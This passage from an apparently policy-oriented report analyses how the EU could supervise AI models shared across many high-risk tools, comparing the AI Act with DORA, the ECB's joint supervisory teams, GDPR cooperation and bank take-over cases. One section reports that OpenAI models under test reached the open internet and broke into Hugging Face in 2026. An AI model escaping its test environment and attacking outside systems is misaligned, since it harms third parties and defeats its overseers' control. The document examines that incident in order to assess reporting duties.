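The condition about replacing the supplier also needs rethinking. DORA addresses interruptions, and a bank that can switch suppliers quickly will not suffer a long one. But nobody switches suppliers to escape a fault they have not noticed. Difficulty of replacement affects how long the harm lasts after someone discovers the fault, so it is a reason to give a model more attention but not a sensible condition for selecting it.

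### The data a dependence test needs

To apply such a test, the AI Office would need to know which model and version each high-risk system uses, what the system is for, and roughly how many people it affects. No single firm has all this information. The Lithuanian firm knows which model its system uses, and the hotel chain knows how many people applied. The model's developer knows its direct customers but not necessarily what they have built, and if anyone can download the model, the developer may not know who uses it.

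DORA avoids a similar problem by requiring the customers to report. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and marks those that support critical or important functions. It reports to its supervisor at least once a year, and the authorities combine the information, so they can detect dependence on a supplier even if the supplier itself has reported nothing.

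The AI equivalent could be a short register, with perhaps a few lines for each system. A national authority can already demand a system's documentation, but requesting it for 1,000 systems to find out which models are widely used would be slow. The register would need a standard name for each model, since firms may buy the same one under different brands. It would also need fairly complete returns. If 120 of the 1,000 systems used a model, its true share would be 12%. If 40 of those 120 did not report and everyone else did, the measured share would be 80 out of 960, or 8.3%, and the model would fall below a 10% threshold.

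Yearly data would also go out of date quickly. A developer may replace its leading model within months, so the firms' latest returns could describe a model that few of them still use. Selecting the developer rather than the model, as DORA selects the supplier rather than each of its services, would avoid repeating the selection with every release.

### How firms could avoid selection

A developer could try to divide its customers among subsidiaries, resellers or versions of the model. If the 300 systems were spread evenly over four versions, each version would have 7.5% of the market and fall below a 10% threshold. Assessing whole groups and counting subcontractors, as DORA does, would deal with subsidiaries and resellers. To deal with multiple versions, the AI Office would have to treat closely related ones as one model, including those that other firms had fine-tuned.

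A developer could also turn customers away to stay at 9%. This is less worrying than a bank that stops growing just below €30 billion, because turning customers away means fewer firms share any fault in the model. It would be more worrying if those customers went to a rival whose model learned from the same "teacher", since both models might have the same weakness while each stayed below the threshold.

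Customers could also distort the count. Under DORA, financial firms themselves mark which contracts support critical functions, and only those contracts count in the first stage. To avoid the duties on high-risk systems, a recruitment firm might describe its tool as a simple aid to organising applications. If many firms did so, the model their tools were built on would look less important than it was.

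Some suppliers, however, want to be selected. A supplier not on DORA's list can apply to join it for a fee of €50,000, and the authorities must answer within six months. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated at the Paris conference that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the regime. They may hope that official oversight will reassure banks still deciding whose model to buy.

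## Staffing joint supervisory teams

A team drawn from the AI Office and national authorities is an obvious choice to examine the models selected for central supervision. The AI Office can demand access to a model, while national authorities receive the complaints and know local employers and languages. The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) has used such teams for banks since 2014.

### How a team works

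An ECB coordinator leads each significant bank's joint supervisory team (JST). A sub-coordinator at each NCA organises the work of that authority's members under the coordinator's guidance. The team follows a yearly examination programme that lists its planned checks and the on-site inspections it wants.

The team drafts decisions but does not take them. Suppose it concludes that a bank needs more capital. The NCA's managers comment on the draft, and ECB managers pass it to the Supervisory Board, whose members normally have five working days to read it. The bank then has two weeks to respond. The team assesses the response and sends a revised draft back to the Board for another five days. The Governing Council then has up to ten working days to object, and if it doesn't, the decision stands. These periods add up to 30 working days, or six weeks, not counting drafting or translation.

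In 2016 the ECB was adopting more than 1,500 supervisory decisions a year, almost half of them about whether individuals were fit to run a bank. The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Supervisory Board delegate some decisions to lower levels, and the ECB agreed to do so for routine ones.

Mixed teams are meant to spread good practice between countries and build a common approach to supervision. They are also meant to combine supervisors from the bank's home country, who know its language and law, with a foreign coordinator, who is somewhat removed from local interests and has less reason to be lenient. The ECB's guide therefore recommends a coordinator from another country. At the time of the audit, 18 of 123 coordinators came from the bank's home country, and the ECB planned to reassign them by mid-2017.

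### The shortage of national staff

The ECB initially budgeted for 403 of its own staff in the teams and aimed for a mix of 25% ECB and 75% national staff. According to the European Court of Auditors, nobody explained this ratio. The ECB replied that it was a widely shared benchmark rather than a formal target. At that ratio, the teams would have needed 1,209 national staff (3 × 403), far more than the national competent authorities supplied.

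| Date | National staff in JSTs (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Implied by the ratio | 1,209 |
| October 2013 | 1,005 |
| June 2014 | 834 |
| September 2014 | 803.5 |
| January 2015 | 801 |
| May 2015 | 830.5 |

The ECB explained that the figure of 1,005 included people who inspected banks or checked their internal models, and who belonged in other units. The fall to 834 may therefore have been mostly a correction to the count. But the ECB thought it had too few people. In September 2015 the chair of the Supervisory Board wrote to all 21 national authorities and asked 12 of them for more staff. Six promised all the staff requested and five promised some. The twelfth refused at first but agreed to part of the request six months later.

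By March 2016 the ECB had increased its own staff in the teams to 455. Adding the 830.5 national staff from May 2015 gives a total of about 1,286, a fifth below the 1,612 originally planned. The ECB's share had risen from 25% to about 35%.

The ECB's own assessments are better evidence of understaffing than the missed ratio, which had no stated basis. The ECB told the national authorities that the SSM had only about 60% as much capacity per bank for ongoing supervision as its American counterparts. An internal review found that staff shortages were worst in the smallest teams, some of which had fewer than two full-time national posts. Most coordinators for smaller banks led between two and four teams at once, and one led five.

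The ECB had little power to correct this. The NCAs had a duty to cooperate, but no binding rule set how many staff they had to provide, and they could reassign their staff as they wished. Some Supervisory Board members said they had never made a commitment and had only answered a survey about current staffing. The ECB could reject a national nominee, but all 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire said it had never rejected one of theirs. The ECB had no criteria for rejecting nominees, and data protection rules limited what it could learn about their qualifications.

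### Members with two managers

Suppose an Irish supervisor spends four days a week on a JST and one on domestic work. This split would be typical, since 14 of the 21 authorities limited JST work to 80% of a member's time. The coordinator directs the supervisor's work on the four JST days, but the Irish authority directs the fifth and also controls appraisal and promotion. If two urgent tasks clash, the supervisor therefore has a good reason to do the Irish one first. The European Court of Auditors called such reporting lines conflicting, while the ECB preferred to call them parallel.

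At first, coordinators had no formal way to tell an NCA how well its staff were working. A pilot scheme in November 2015 introduced official feedback, but only on sub-coordinators. Of the authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire, 80% received feedback on their JST members and only 33% took it into account in their own appraisals. National law may prevent some authorities from using this feedback.

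The teams also had more ordinary problems. In the largest teams, sub-coordinators assigned most of the tasks, and the coordinator sometimes knew little about how efficiently they did so. Until September 2016, national members could not open the shared mailbox that banks used to write to the team. National and ECB members sometimes put the same question separately to specialists at their own institutions.

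### Home supervisors and inspections

The teams also mixed nationalities less than planned. In most teams for the largest banks, at least 70% of the staff came from the bank's home country, and the share was often higher for smaller banks.

On-site inspections, carried out by separate teams that report to the JST, depended even more on national staff. Of the 235 inspections in the first ten months of 2015, the ECB led 29, or 12%, and supplied 8% of the inspectors. Supervisors from the bank's home country, or from another country where it operated, led almost all the rest. Leadership mattered because the head of an inspection could refuse the ECB's requests to change the substance of the report. The ECB then recorded the refusal, but the bank received the unchanged report.

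Few inspectors worked abroad, partly because an authority that sent someone to inspect a foreign bank lost that person for weeks and, at first, could also have to cover the travel. The Supervisory Board agreed in September 2015 to reimburse all travel expenses, but not salaries. Skills were another constraint. A survey in February 2015 found that only three authorities could supply every skill that inspections required. The JSTs requested 576 inspections for 2015 and the ECB approved 250. It considered some of the others unjustified and lacked the staff for the rest.

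The ECB withheld inspection files, decisions on individual banks and the Supervisory Board's minutes, arguing that they were outside the auditors' mandate. The European Court of Auditors could therefore assess how the ECB staffed the teams much better than what the teams achieved, and its findings don't show that the teams missed problems at banks.

Research on the teams' results is more encouraging. Haselmann and colleagues found that the ECB was stricter with the German banks they studied, even though JSTs consisted largely of home-country staff. This suggests that who directs a team and makes the decisions may matter more than where its members come from. But the ECB also seemed to know less about the banks' borrowers, so the teams may not have passed on everything their national members knew.

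### The 2023 audit and later changes

The auditors reported in 2023 on how the ECB supervises banks' credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. Nine of 22 national supervisors were still supplying too few people to the JSTs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023), and the ECB had decided not to increase its own headcount from 2023.

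In its reply, the ECB (2023) put the total shortfall at 4% of the staff that national authorities had committed in 2019, and said the gap had narrowed since 2016. Both figures can be true if the shortage was concentrated in some of the authorities. If all 22 had promised equal numbers of staff and 13 had provided exactly that many, a 4% total shortfall would mean the other nine were about 10% short on average.

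The ECB stressed that it had no formal power to make national authorities keep their staffing commitments. The auditors had recommended in 2016 that it write those commitments into the Framework Regulation, but the ECB thought this unnecessary because the SSM rests on cooperation in good faith. If coordinators cannot resolve a staff shortage through discussion, the ECB raises it with the authority's senior managers. The ECB promised to review by mid-2024 whether it needed a more formal procedure. However, it acknowledged that national law can limit an authority's staff regardless of the risks at the banks it supervises. SSM procedures cannot remove such a limit.

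By then, the ECB also had each JST's leaders agree every year on the mix of staff the team should have, and the Supervisory Board received the results. A new staff directory let supervisors list their languages and expertise, but most of its 6,500 active users had not yet created a profile.

Inspections still relied heavily on the national authorities. The ECB supplied about 7% of the staff for on-site work, slightly less than in 2015. It approved 43 new permanent posts for 2023 and a further 22 for 2024 and 2025, but these were meant to replace outside consultants in inspections and in checks of banks' internal models, not staff from the national authorities.

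### Joint teams under DORA, AMLA and the AI Act

Later EU laws have copied the joint team. DORA creates a joint examination team for each critical technology supplier, and AMLA will have a joint supervisory team for each firm it supervises directly. The AI Act only allows some forms of joint work.

| Law | What the joint work covers | Who leads or coordinates | National participants |
|---|---|---|---|
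| SSM | One significant bank | ECB official | Staff of the NCAs |
| DORA | One critical supplier | Official of the Lead Overseer | Mainly staff of the customers' supervisors |
| AMLA | One selected firm | AMLA official | Staff of the firm's national supervisors |
| AI Act, Article 75a(7) | Systems that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | Experts and investigators whose authority agrees |
| AI Act, Article 74(11) | A category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two countries | National authorities, with support from the AI Office | Authorities that choose to take part |

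DORA's team is the closest model for AI because its national members come mainly from the authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. They therefore know how firms use the service and what happens when it fails. The supplier's fees cover the team's costs, so an authority doesn't have to pay for work that mostly benefits other countries. Neither DORA's arrangement nor AMLA's has much of a track record, because DORA's list of suppliers is only a year old and AMLA hasn't begun direct supervision yet.

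Article 75a(7), which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in July 2026, lets the AI Office appoint national experts, auditors and investigative teams if the authorities they work for agree. The AI Office therefore depends on goodwill roughly as much as the ECB does, although national authorities have a general duty to give it the assistance it needs. The AI Office may also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf in that authority's own country.

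These powers apply only to the systems in the AI Office's remit. For example, a Lithuanian official could help the Office examine the model developer's own recruitment tool, but Article 75a(7) does not cover an investigation of the model itself. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts for that work, but does not specify whether an official of a national authority could be one.

Article 74(11) has the opposite limitation, since it can bring together authorities that supervise independent firms' tools but does not cover the model. Lithuania and Ireland could propose a joint investigation of recruitment tools, which the AI Office would help coordinate. But they would first need grounds to believe the tools presented a serious risk in more than one country, and an authority that has seen only one faulty tool may not have such grounds. If the AI Office were evaluating the model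 at the same time, three groups could be studying the same fault under different rules, with no one in charge of all three.

### How many people the AI Office has

The central half of a joint team would have to come from a small staff. On 28 July 2026, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether these were in addition to the 36 or largely the same people. A New York Times article of 27 September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40, so the unit had probably not doubled by then.

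The whole unit has fewer staff than the average JST for one of the largest banks had in 2016. It has about one evaluator for each of the more than 30 model providers it supervises. The comparison is rough, because other parts of the AI Office also work on enforcement and banks file far more routine reports. Still, a unit this small cannot examine every model closely. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that enforcement will follow complaints rather than systematic checks for now, and reports that eight think tanks have called for 160 staff by 2030.

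### A team for one shared model

Suppose, as before, that small firms in 20 countries have built 300 high-risk systems on one model. A team of ten full-time staff might look like this:

| Members | From | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | AI Office | 1 | Sets the programme and directs the team |
| Model evaluators | AI Office | 3 | Test the model and compare its versions |
| Investigators | National authorities where the systems affect most people | 4 | Get access to the systems and follow up complaints |
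| Discrimination specialist | A national equality body | 1 | Judges which differences in treatment matter |
| Language testers | Other national authorities, part-time | 1 in total | Write and check test cases in other languages |

If all 36 AI Office evaluators joined teams, with four on each, there could be nine teams. Those teams would also need 54 national staff, an average of two from each member state, which may be too many for states that have barely set up an authority. But the AI Office would not need a team for every provider if it chose models by how many systems and people depended on them.

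In its first programme, the team could send 2,000 pairs of invented answers through each of 15 recruitment tools, with only one answer in each pair phrased like a late learner's. At the 5.8% rate that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, each tool would treat the two applicants differently in about 116 pairs, enough to distinguish a two-to-one bias from chance. The investigators would get access to the tools, and the evaluators would swap the model in any that showed the same bias. The team would need to update the programme with each major release of the model.

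The coordinator should direct all the members' work on the model. To avoid the SSM's problem of team members having two managers, the investigators could join full-time for two years while staying in their own countries, close to the complaints. Losing an experienced person would be hard for a small authority, so the AI Office might have to accept part-time members from some countries. No member should lead the examination of a firm from their own country, so someone other than the Lithuanian investigator would lead the work on the Lithuanian tool.

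The coordinator should also assess each national member every year, and the home authority should have to use that assessment in decisions on pay and promotion. This would give members a reason to put the team's work first, though some countries might need to change their laws to allow it. It would not remove the concern raised by Carletti and colleagues that local staff search less hard for information when they expect to dislike the centre's decision.

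The model's developer should pay for the team, as critical suppliers pay for their oversight under DORA and banks pay for the ECB's supervision. If each post costs €130,000 a year including overheads, a team of ten costs €1.3 million a year, or 0.13% of turnover for a developer with sales of €1 billion. The EU budget would have to pay for the team if the developer gave the model away and earned little from it. The AI Office's existing power to recover costs would not be enough, because it covers only systems in the Office's remit and only cases of non-compliance, so a team that found nothing wrong with a model could not recover the cost of testing it.

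The fee could also help when a national authority fails to send anyone, a problem the ECB never solved. The law could fix the number of national seats and assign part of the fee to each. If an authority left its seat empty for three months, the AI Office could use that seat's money to hire an outside expert. The expert would lack the authority's power to demand a firm's documents, so the team would still need the authority's help to examine the tools in its country.

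## Moving reports, requests and evidence between the levels

A joint team would study only a few models, after someone had noticed that they needed studying. Until then, a fault in a shared model appears as separate problems in different tools, reported to different authorities. Connecting these problems depends on what the national authorities and the AI Office tell each other.

### Following one fault through the AI Act

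Suppose in 2028 the Irish hotel chain tells the Lithuanian firm that the firm's recruitment tool seems to reject good applicants who learned the language late. If using the tool has breached EU discrimination law, the firm must report a "serious incident". The term covers deaths, serious damage and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the firm must report as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after the firm or, where applicable, the hotel chain learned of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The firm reports to the authority where the incident occurred, so the Irish authority gets the report and the Lithuanian one may not. The Irish authority must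 immediately notify the Commission, even if it takes no action itself.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. An inherited fault could still go unnoticed, because Article 73 does not require the firm to name the model its tool is built on, or the Commission to compare reports by model. It also covers only serious incidents, so an authority can keep ordinary complaints from applicants to itself. The legal analysis *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for a serious incident as vague and questions whether authorities will interpret it uniformly.

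After reporting, the firm must investigate. It may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later study of the cause without first telling the authorities. This rule does not bind the model's developer, who could replace the model the next day, and the Irish authority would then be unable to reproduce the low scores. The AI Office can order companies to preserve data about systems in its remit, but this power does not cover a model that an independent firm's tool is built on.

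The Irish authority can ask the developer for the model's technical documentation, which the European Commission says developers must provide to national authorities on request. That documentation may not cover late learners. If the authority has made every appropriate effort and still needs more information about the model to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool complies. If the firm took the full 15 days to report and the authority then spent two months asking the firm and the developer for information, the Office's reply would arrive about 15 weeks after the firm learned of the problem.

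The 30-day deadline is useful, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the AI Office decides which information is relevant. The request also concerns only one tool. If an Estonian authority asks about the same model because of an essay grader, the AI Office will have both requests, but Article 75(3) does not require it to put the two authorities in touch or to examine the model.

The Irish authority can request such an examination separately. *Article 88* lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's developer where this is necessary and proportionate to help them do their work. It sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

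If the Irish authority concludes that the Lithuanian tool also breaks the rules in other countries, Article 79 requires it to tell the Commission and the other member states. But the warning would be about the Lithuanian tool, so an authority that supervises a rival tool built on the same model might not realise that the rival tool had the same problem.

### When the AI Office supervises the tool

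If the faulty tool belongs to the model's developer, the AI Office supervises it. The developer reports the incident to the Office, which must promptly pass the information to one national authority, in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Luxembourg and the rejected applicants are in Ireland, the Office must tell Luxembourg's authority. The Irish authority has no equivalent right to be told, although it is better placed to find other applicants with the same complaint.

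The Office also sends the Luxembourg authority a copy of any request for information it makes to the developer, and notifies that authority before an inspection. The Office must notify the Irish authority only if it intends to restrict the tool in Ireland or take it off the Irish market.

An Irish authority that hears of the problem some other way can ask the Office to act. The authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it thinks the company broke and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact, which is a problem for any country that has not set one up. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must explain a refusal. If the tool assesses 5,000 applicants a month in Ireland, it could assess 20,000 before the Irish authority learned whether the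 Office would act.

If the Office investigates, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point, but not confidential information. The European Parliament and Council give the opening of proceedings, fines and recalls as examples. A second provision, in Article 75a, lets an authority send a request whenever it has "reason to suspect" a breach. This test is easier to meet, but the provision has no deadline of its own.

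| Sender | Recipient | What the sender passes on or asks for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of an independent high-risk tool | Authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident report | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| That authority | Commission | Notice of the incident | Immediately |
| AI Office | Authority in the provider's or representative's country | Incident involving a tool in the Office's remit | Promptly |
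| National authority | AI Office | Information about the model under a high-risk tool | 30 days for the information |
| National authority | AI Office | Action on a tool in the Office's remit | Four months for an answer |
| National authority | Commission | Use of its powers over a model's developer | None |
| Downstream firm | AI Office | Complaint about a model's developer | None |
| AI Office | All national authorities | Warning of a suspected fault in a shared model | No general duty to send one |

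The missing duty in the last row matters most for faults inherited from a shared model. The Act comes closer to imposing it for general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that a recruiter could use directly to rank applicants. If a national authority has good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules when used for a high-risk purpose, it must evaluate the system with the AI Office and inform the AI Board and the other authorities. Specialised tools built on the same model do not trigger that duty.

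### Complaints and trade secrets

The Lithuanian firm can also use its right under Article 89 to complain directly to the AI Office about the model's developer. The firm must give its name and explain why it qualifies to complain. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace, especially if the details of the complaint would reveal who made it. The Commission's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from eligible individuals with a professional connection to an AI company.

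A rejected applicant can use a different form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which covers only systems in the AI Office's remit. If an applicant complains about another system, the Office will tell them it is outside its remit and, if they have consented, may refer the complaint to the right national authority. If the applicant ignores the consent question, the Irish authority may not receive the complaint.

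Confidentiality limits what supervisors can do with the information they obtain. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act gives sensitive information to smaller audiences, who must keep it confidential. The Irish authority might learn from the AI Office why the model scores late learners low, but be unable to tell the Lithuanian firm, which needs to know this to correct its tool.

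Confidentiality need not stop supervisors from warning each other. Article 78 of the EU AI Act preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and a warning can be useful without containing secrets. It could give the model's name and version, the kind of applicant affected, and a set of test answers that reveals the fault. Another authority could run those answers through the tools in its own country without seeing the developer's code.

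### What pooling reports would gain

Suppose that each of 27 national authorities normally receives one report of a serious incident a month, and that a faulty update to a shared model doubles the average to two. If incidents otherwise occur independently, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the probability of at least k incidents is

P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

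Suppose 27 national authorities each receive an average of one incident report a month about systems built on the same foundation model, and an update to the model doubles that rate. An authority that raises an alarm at four incidents in a month has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm in a normal month. After the update, its chance of raising an alarm is only 14% a month, so it would take seven months on average to notice the change. If the authorities pooled their reports, the average monthly total would rise from 27 to 54. An alarm set at 39 incidents would have about the same false alarm rate and a 99% chance of going off in the first month after the update.

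Pooling works because chance matters less in a larger total. The update raises one authority's count by 1 on average, which equals that count's usual standard deviation. It raises the pooled count by 27 on average, which is more than five times the usual standard deviation of about 5.2.

| Arrangement | Alarm in a normal month | Alarm in a month after the update |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, alarm at 4 incidents | 1.9% | 14% |
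| At least one of the 27 authorities reaches 4 | 40% | 98% |
| At least three of the 27 authorities reach 4 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Pooled count, alarm at 39 incidents | 1.7% | 99% |

Without pooling their counts, at least one authority would almost certainly have an alarm go off after the update. But at least one alarm also goes off in 40% of normal months, so that authority would have little reason to think it had found anything. If the authorities shared only their alarms, and investigated when three went off in the same month, they would detect the update 76% of the time. That is much better than working alone, but it still loses information that sharing the counts would preserve.

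The result also depends on sorting reports by model. If only nine of the 27 normal incidents involve tools on the faulty model, doubling those nine raises the total to 36, and the pooled alarm at 39 goes off only 33% of the time. A separate alarm for that model, set at 16, would go off 71% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Requiring firms to name the model and its version in each incident report would therefore be worth the small amount of extra work.

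The number of reports may not reflect how unfair a tool is. A television programme about unfair recruitment software could double reports in every country even if no model had changed. Subtle unfairness may produce few reports, because rejected applicants rarely see how the tool scored anyone else. An alarm based on reports pooled across countries would therefore only help supervisors decide where to begin testing.

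National authorities can pool reports and still make their own decisions. The AI Office could count the reports, since the Commission already receives notice of serious incidents, or one national authority could do it for the others. After an alarm, the Lithuanian authority would still decide what to do about the Lithuanian tool. This makes pooling attractive even to governments that think the AI Office already has too much power.

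### Sharing cases under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, goes further by requiring authorities to make decisions together. National authorities enforce it, but Marcelin notes that they must cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead and drafts a decision. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object, and if they cannot settle the dispute, the European Data Protection Board issues a binding decision.

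The process can be slow. Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and sent its draft decision to the other authorities two years later. Eight objected. The Board ruled in July 2021, and that September the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million, after first proposing between €30 million and €50 million. The inquiry took about three times as long as the dispute that followed. Removing the other authorities' right to object would therefore have saved only part of the time, and it would have left WhatsApp with a much smaller fine.

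The EU adopted new procedural rules for these cases in November 2025, and they will apply from April 2027. They normally limit an investigation to 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, and require the lead authority to send the others an early summary of the key issues. The early summary may matter as much as the deadline, because it lets the other authorities object before the lead authority has spent two years on a draft.

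The AI Act has no lead authority for a tool like the Lithuanian one. National authorities therefore don't have to wait for one country to act, but the Irish and Estonian authorities could investigate the same fault separately and reach different conclusions. The Act's four-month limit does not solve the GDPR's problem of delay, because it covers only the AI Office's decision whether to use its powers, and the Office could decide to act within four months but take years to finish.

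### The Hugging Face incident

Exchanges between authorities cannot help if the company that knows about a problem doesn't report it. OpenAI had warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test.

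Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on its blog on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reported. The AI Office had already been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models and holding regular discussions with them for almost a year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it could not compel them to answer until 2 August.

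It is less clear that OpenAI broke a reporting duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The small-business association Digital SME points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and so was covered by this duty. But Constantin reports that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The obvious gap would be an incident caused entirely by an unreleased model. The warning signs in May and June are a harder case, because a model that escapes its test environment without harming anyone may not have caused a "serious incident".

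OpenAI's later conduct does not settle what the law requires. The company filed one report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). In another case that September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

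National authorities have an even weaker claim to this information. Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report to them only "as appropriate", so an authority supervising dozens of tools built on a model may not hear that the model has caused an incident elsewhere. Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold have no such duty, even towards the AI Office, however many recruitment tools depend on those models.

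Telling all 27 countries at once is sometimes unwise. If the developer has not yet repaired a security weakness, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help attackers. The AI Office could first tell only the authorities whose firms need to act, then warn the rest once a repair is available. There is little reason to wait if a fault unfairly lowers applicants' scores, because attackers have little use for the information and each day of delay means more rejections.

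## Checking national supervisors, taking over cases and answering for decisions

A warning about a shared model does not help rejected applicants if the authority that receives it does not act. Someone else has to notice the inaction and have the power to step in. In banking, the ECB has that role, even for the 1,828 less significant banks that national authorities supervise.

### How the ECB checks national banking supervisors

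The Council of the European Union made NCAs answer to the ECB for how they supervise less significant banks. The NCAs report regularly on their supervision and inform the ECB of the measures they take. In some cases they must also notify it of important procedures and send it drafts of important decisions. The ECB can comment on a draft or ask for further work, but the NCA still makes the decision.

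The ECB also sets common standards through regulations, guidelines and general instructions. For example, it could instruct every NCA to examine banks that lend heavily to property developers. The wording covers "groups or categories" of banks, so the ECB does not seem able to issue a general instruction about a single named bank. If it has doubts about one bank, it can demand information from that bank or inspect it while the NCA stays in charge.

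The ECB can raise, but not lower, the extra capital that national authorities require banks to hold against a downturn, known as capital buffers. If a national authority plans a buffer of 1%, it must give the ECB ten working days' notice and consider any objection. The ECB can then impose 1.5% itself. This power therefore protects only against national authorities that are too lenient.

The strongest power, in Article 6(5)(b) of the founding regulation, lets the ECB take over direct supervision of a less significant bank "at any time" when this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. The ECB can act at the NCA's request, or on its own initiative after consulting the NCA. The Framework Regulation lists factors for the ECB to weigh when it acts on its own initiative, such as the bank's links to other banks and whether the NCA has ignored ECB instructions.

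### PNB Banka, 2016 to 2019

PNB Banka was Latvia's sixth-largest bank, with assets of €550 million, and did much of its business with customers outside the country. The General Court's *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022) describes most of the bank's supervisory history, and the European Central Bank's *ECB has assessed that AS PNB Banka in Latvia was failing* (2019) covers the last steps.

| Date | Event |
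|---|---|
| February 2016 | The Latvian supervisor restricts the bank's activities and tells it to strengthen its capital |
| September 2017 | A joint group of Latvian and ECB supervisors starts to monitor the bank as a crisis case |
| December 2017 | The bank and its shareholders begin arbitration against Latvia over "excessive" supervision |
| 30 September 2018 | The arbitration body recommends that Latvia not move to withdraw the bank's licence |
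| 21 December 2018 | The Latvian supervisor asks the ECB to take over |
| 21 January 2019 | The ECB adopts a decision to inspect the bank |
| 4 April 2019 | The ECB's direct supervision begins |
| 11 July 2019 | The ECB orders the bank to repair its capital by set dates |
| 12 August 2019 | The inspection ends, with signs that the bank owes more than it owns |
| 15 August 2019 | The ECB declares the bank failing or likely to fail |

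The ECB took over supervision of the bank 19 months after joining the crisis group, and the bank lasted another 133 days. The ECB had known for some time that the Latvian supervisor was being patient. In October 2018 the chair of its Supervisory Board wrote that the bank had received repeated extensions and had faced no strict measures beyond demands for more capital, provisions and recovery steps. The ECB could have acted on that assessment at any time, but it took over only after the Latvian supervisor asked it to.

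The Latvian supervisor asked the ECB to take over because of the arbitration, according to The Baltic Times' *ECB will take over direct supervision of AS PNB Banka in Latvia* (2019). The ECB thought the arbitrators' recommendation prevented the supervisor from using all its powers. A take-over can therefore be useful when a national authority is competent and willing but not fully free to act.

The bank had also asked the ECB to step in, expecting it to be more impartial than the Latvian supervisor. In 2018 the bank complained that the governor of Latvia's central bank had used his influence over the supervisor to seek bribes. Prosecutors charged the governor with taking bribes, but in connection with a different bank. The ECB found no sign that the measures against PNB Banka were excessive.

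The inspection was probably more valuable than the change of supervisor. The ECB ordered it while the bank was still under national supervision, and within five months inspectors had found a large shortfall in the money set aside for bad loans. The ECB could have ordered the same inspection in 2017. It is unclear whether that would have saved the bank, since the inspectors might only have found the shortfall sooner.

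### Pilatus Bank and the limits of a take-over

The ECB became involved in the trouble at Pilatus Bank in Malta only after American authorities arrested the bank's owner in March 2018 and accused him of evading sanctions on Iran. It withdrew the bank's licence that November. In *Pilatus Bank and Pilatus Holding v ECB* (2022), the bank relied on the presumption of innocence, but the General Court accepted that an indictment could damage the owner's reputation enough to matter. By the time of the judgment, an American court had dismissed the charges because prosecutors had withheld evidence.

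The European Banking Authority had already concluded in July 2018 that Malta's anti-money-laundering authority had breached EU law in its supervision of the bank. The Maltese authority had found serious shortcomings at the bank in 2016 but imposed no penalty.

Taking over supervision of Pilatus in 2016 would not have solved this, because preventing money laundering is not one of the ECB's tasks. The ECB would have supervised the bank's capital and governance, but Malta would still have been responsible for the anti-money-laundering checks, which mattered most. Similarly, if the AI Office took over supervision of the Lithuanian recruitment tool, it could enforce the AI Act, but national equality bodies and courts would still apply discrimination law.

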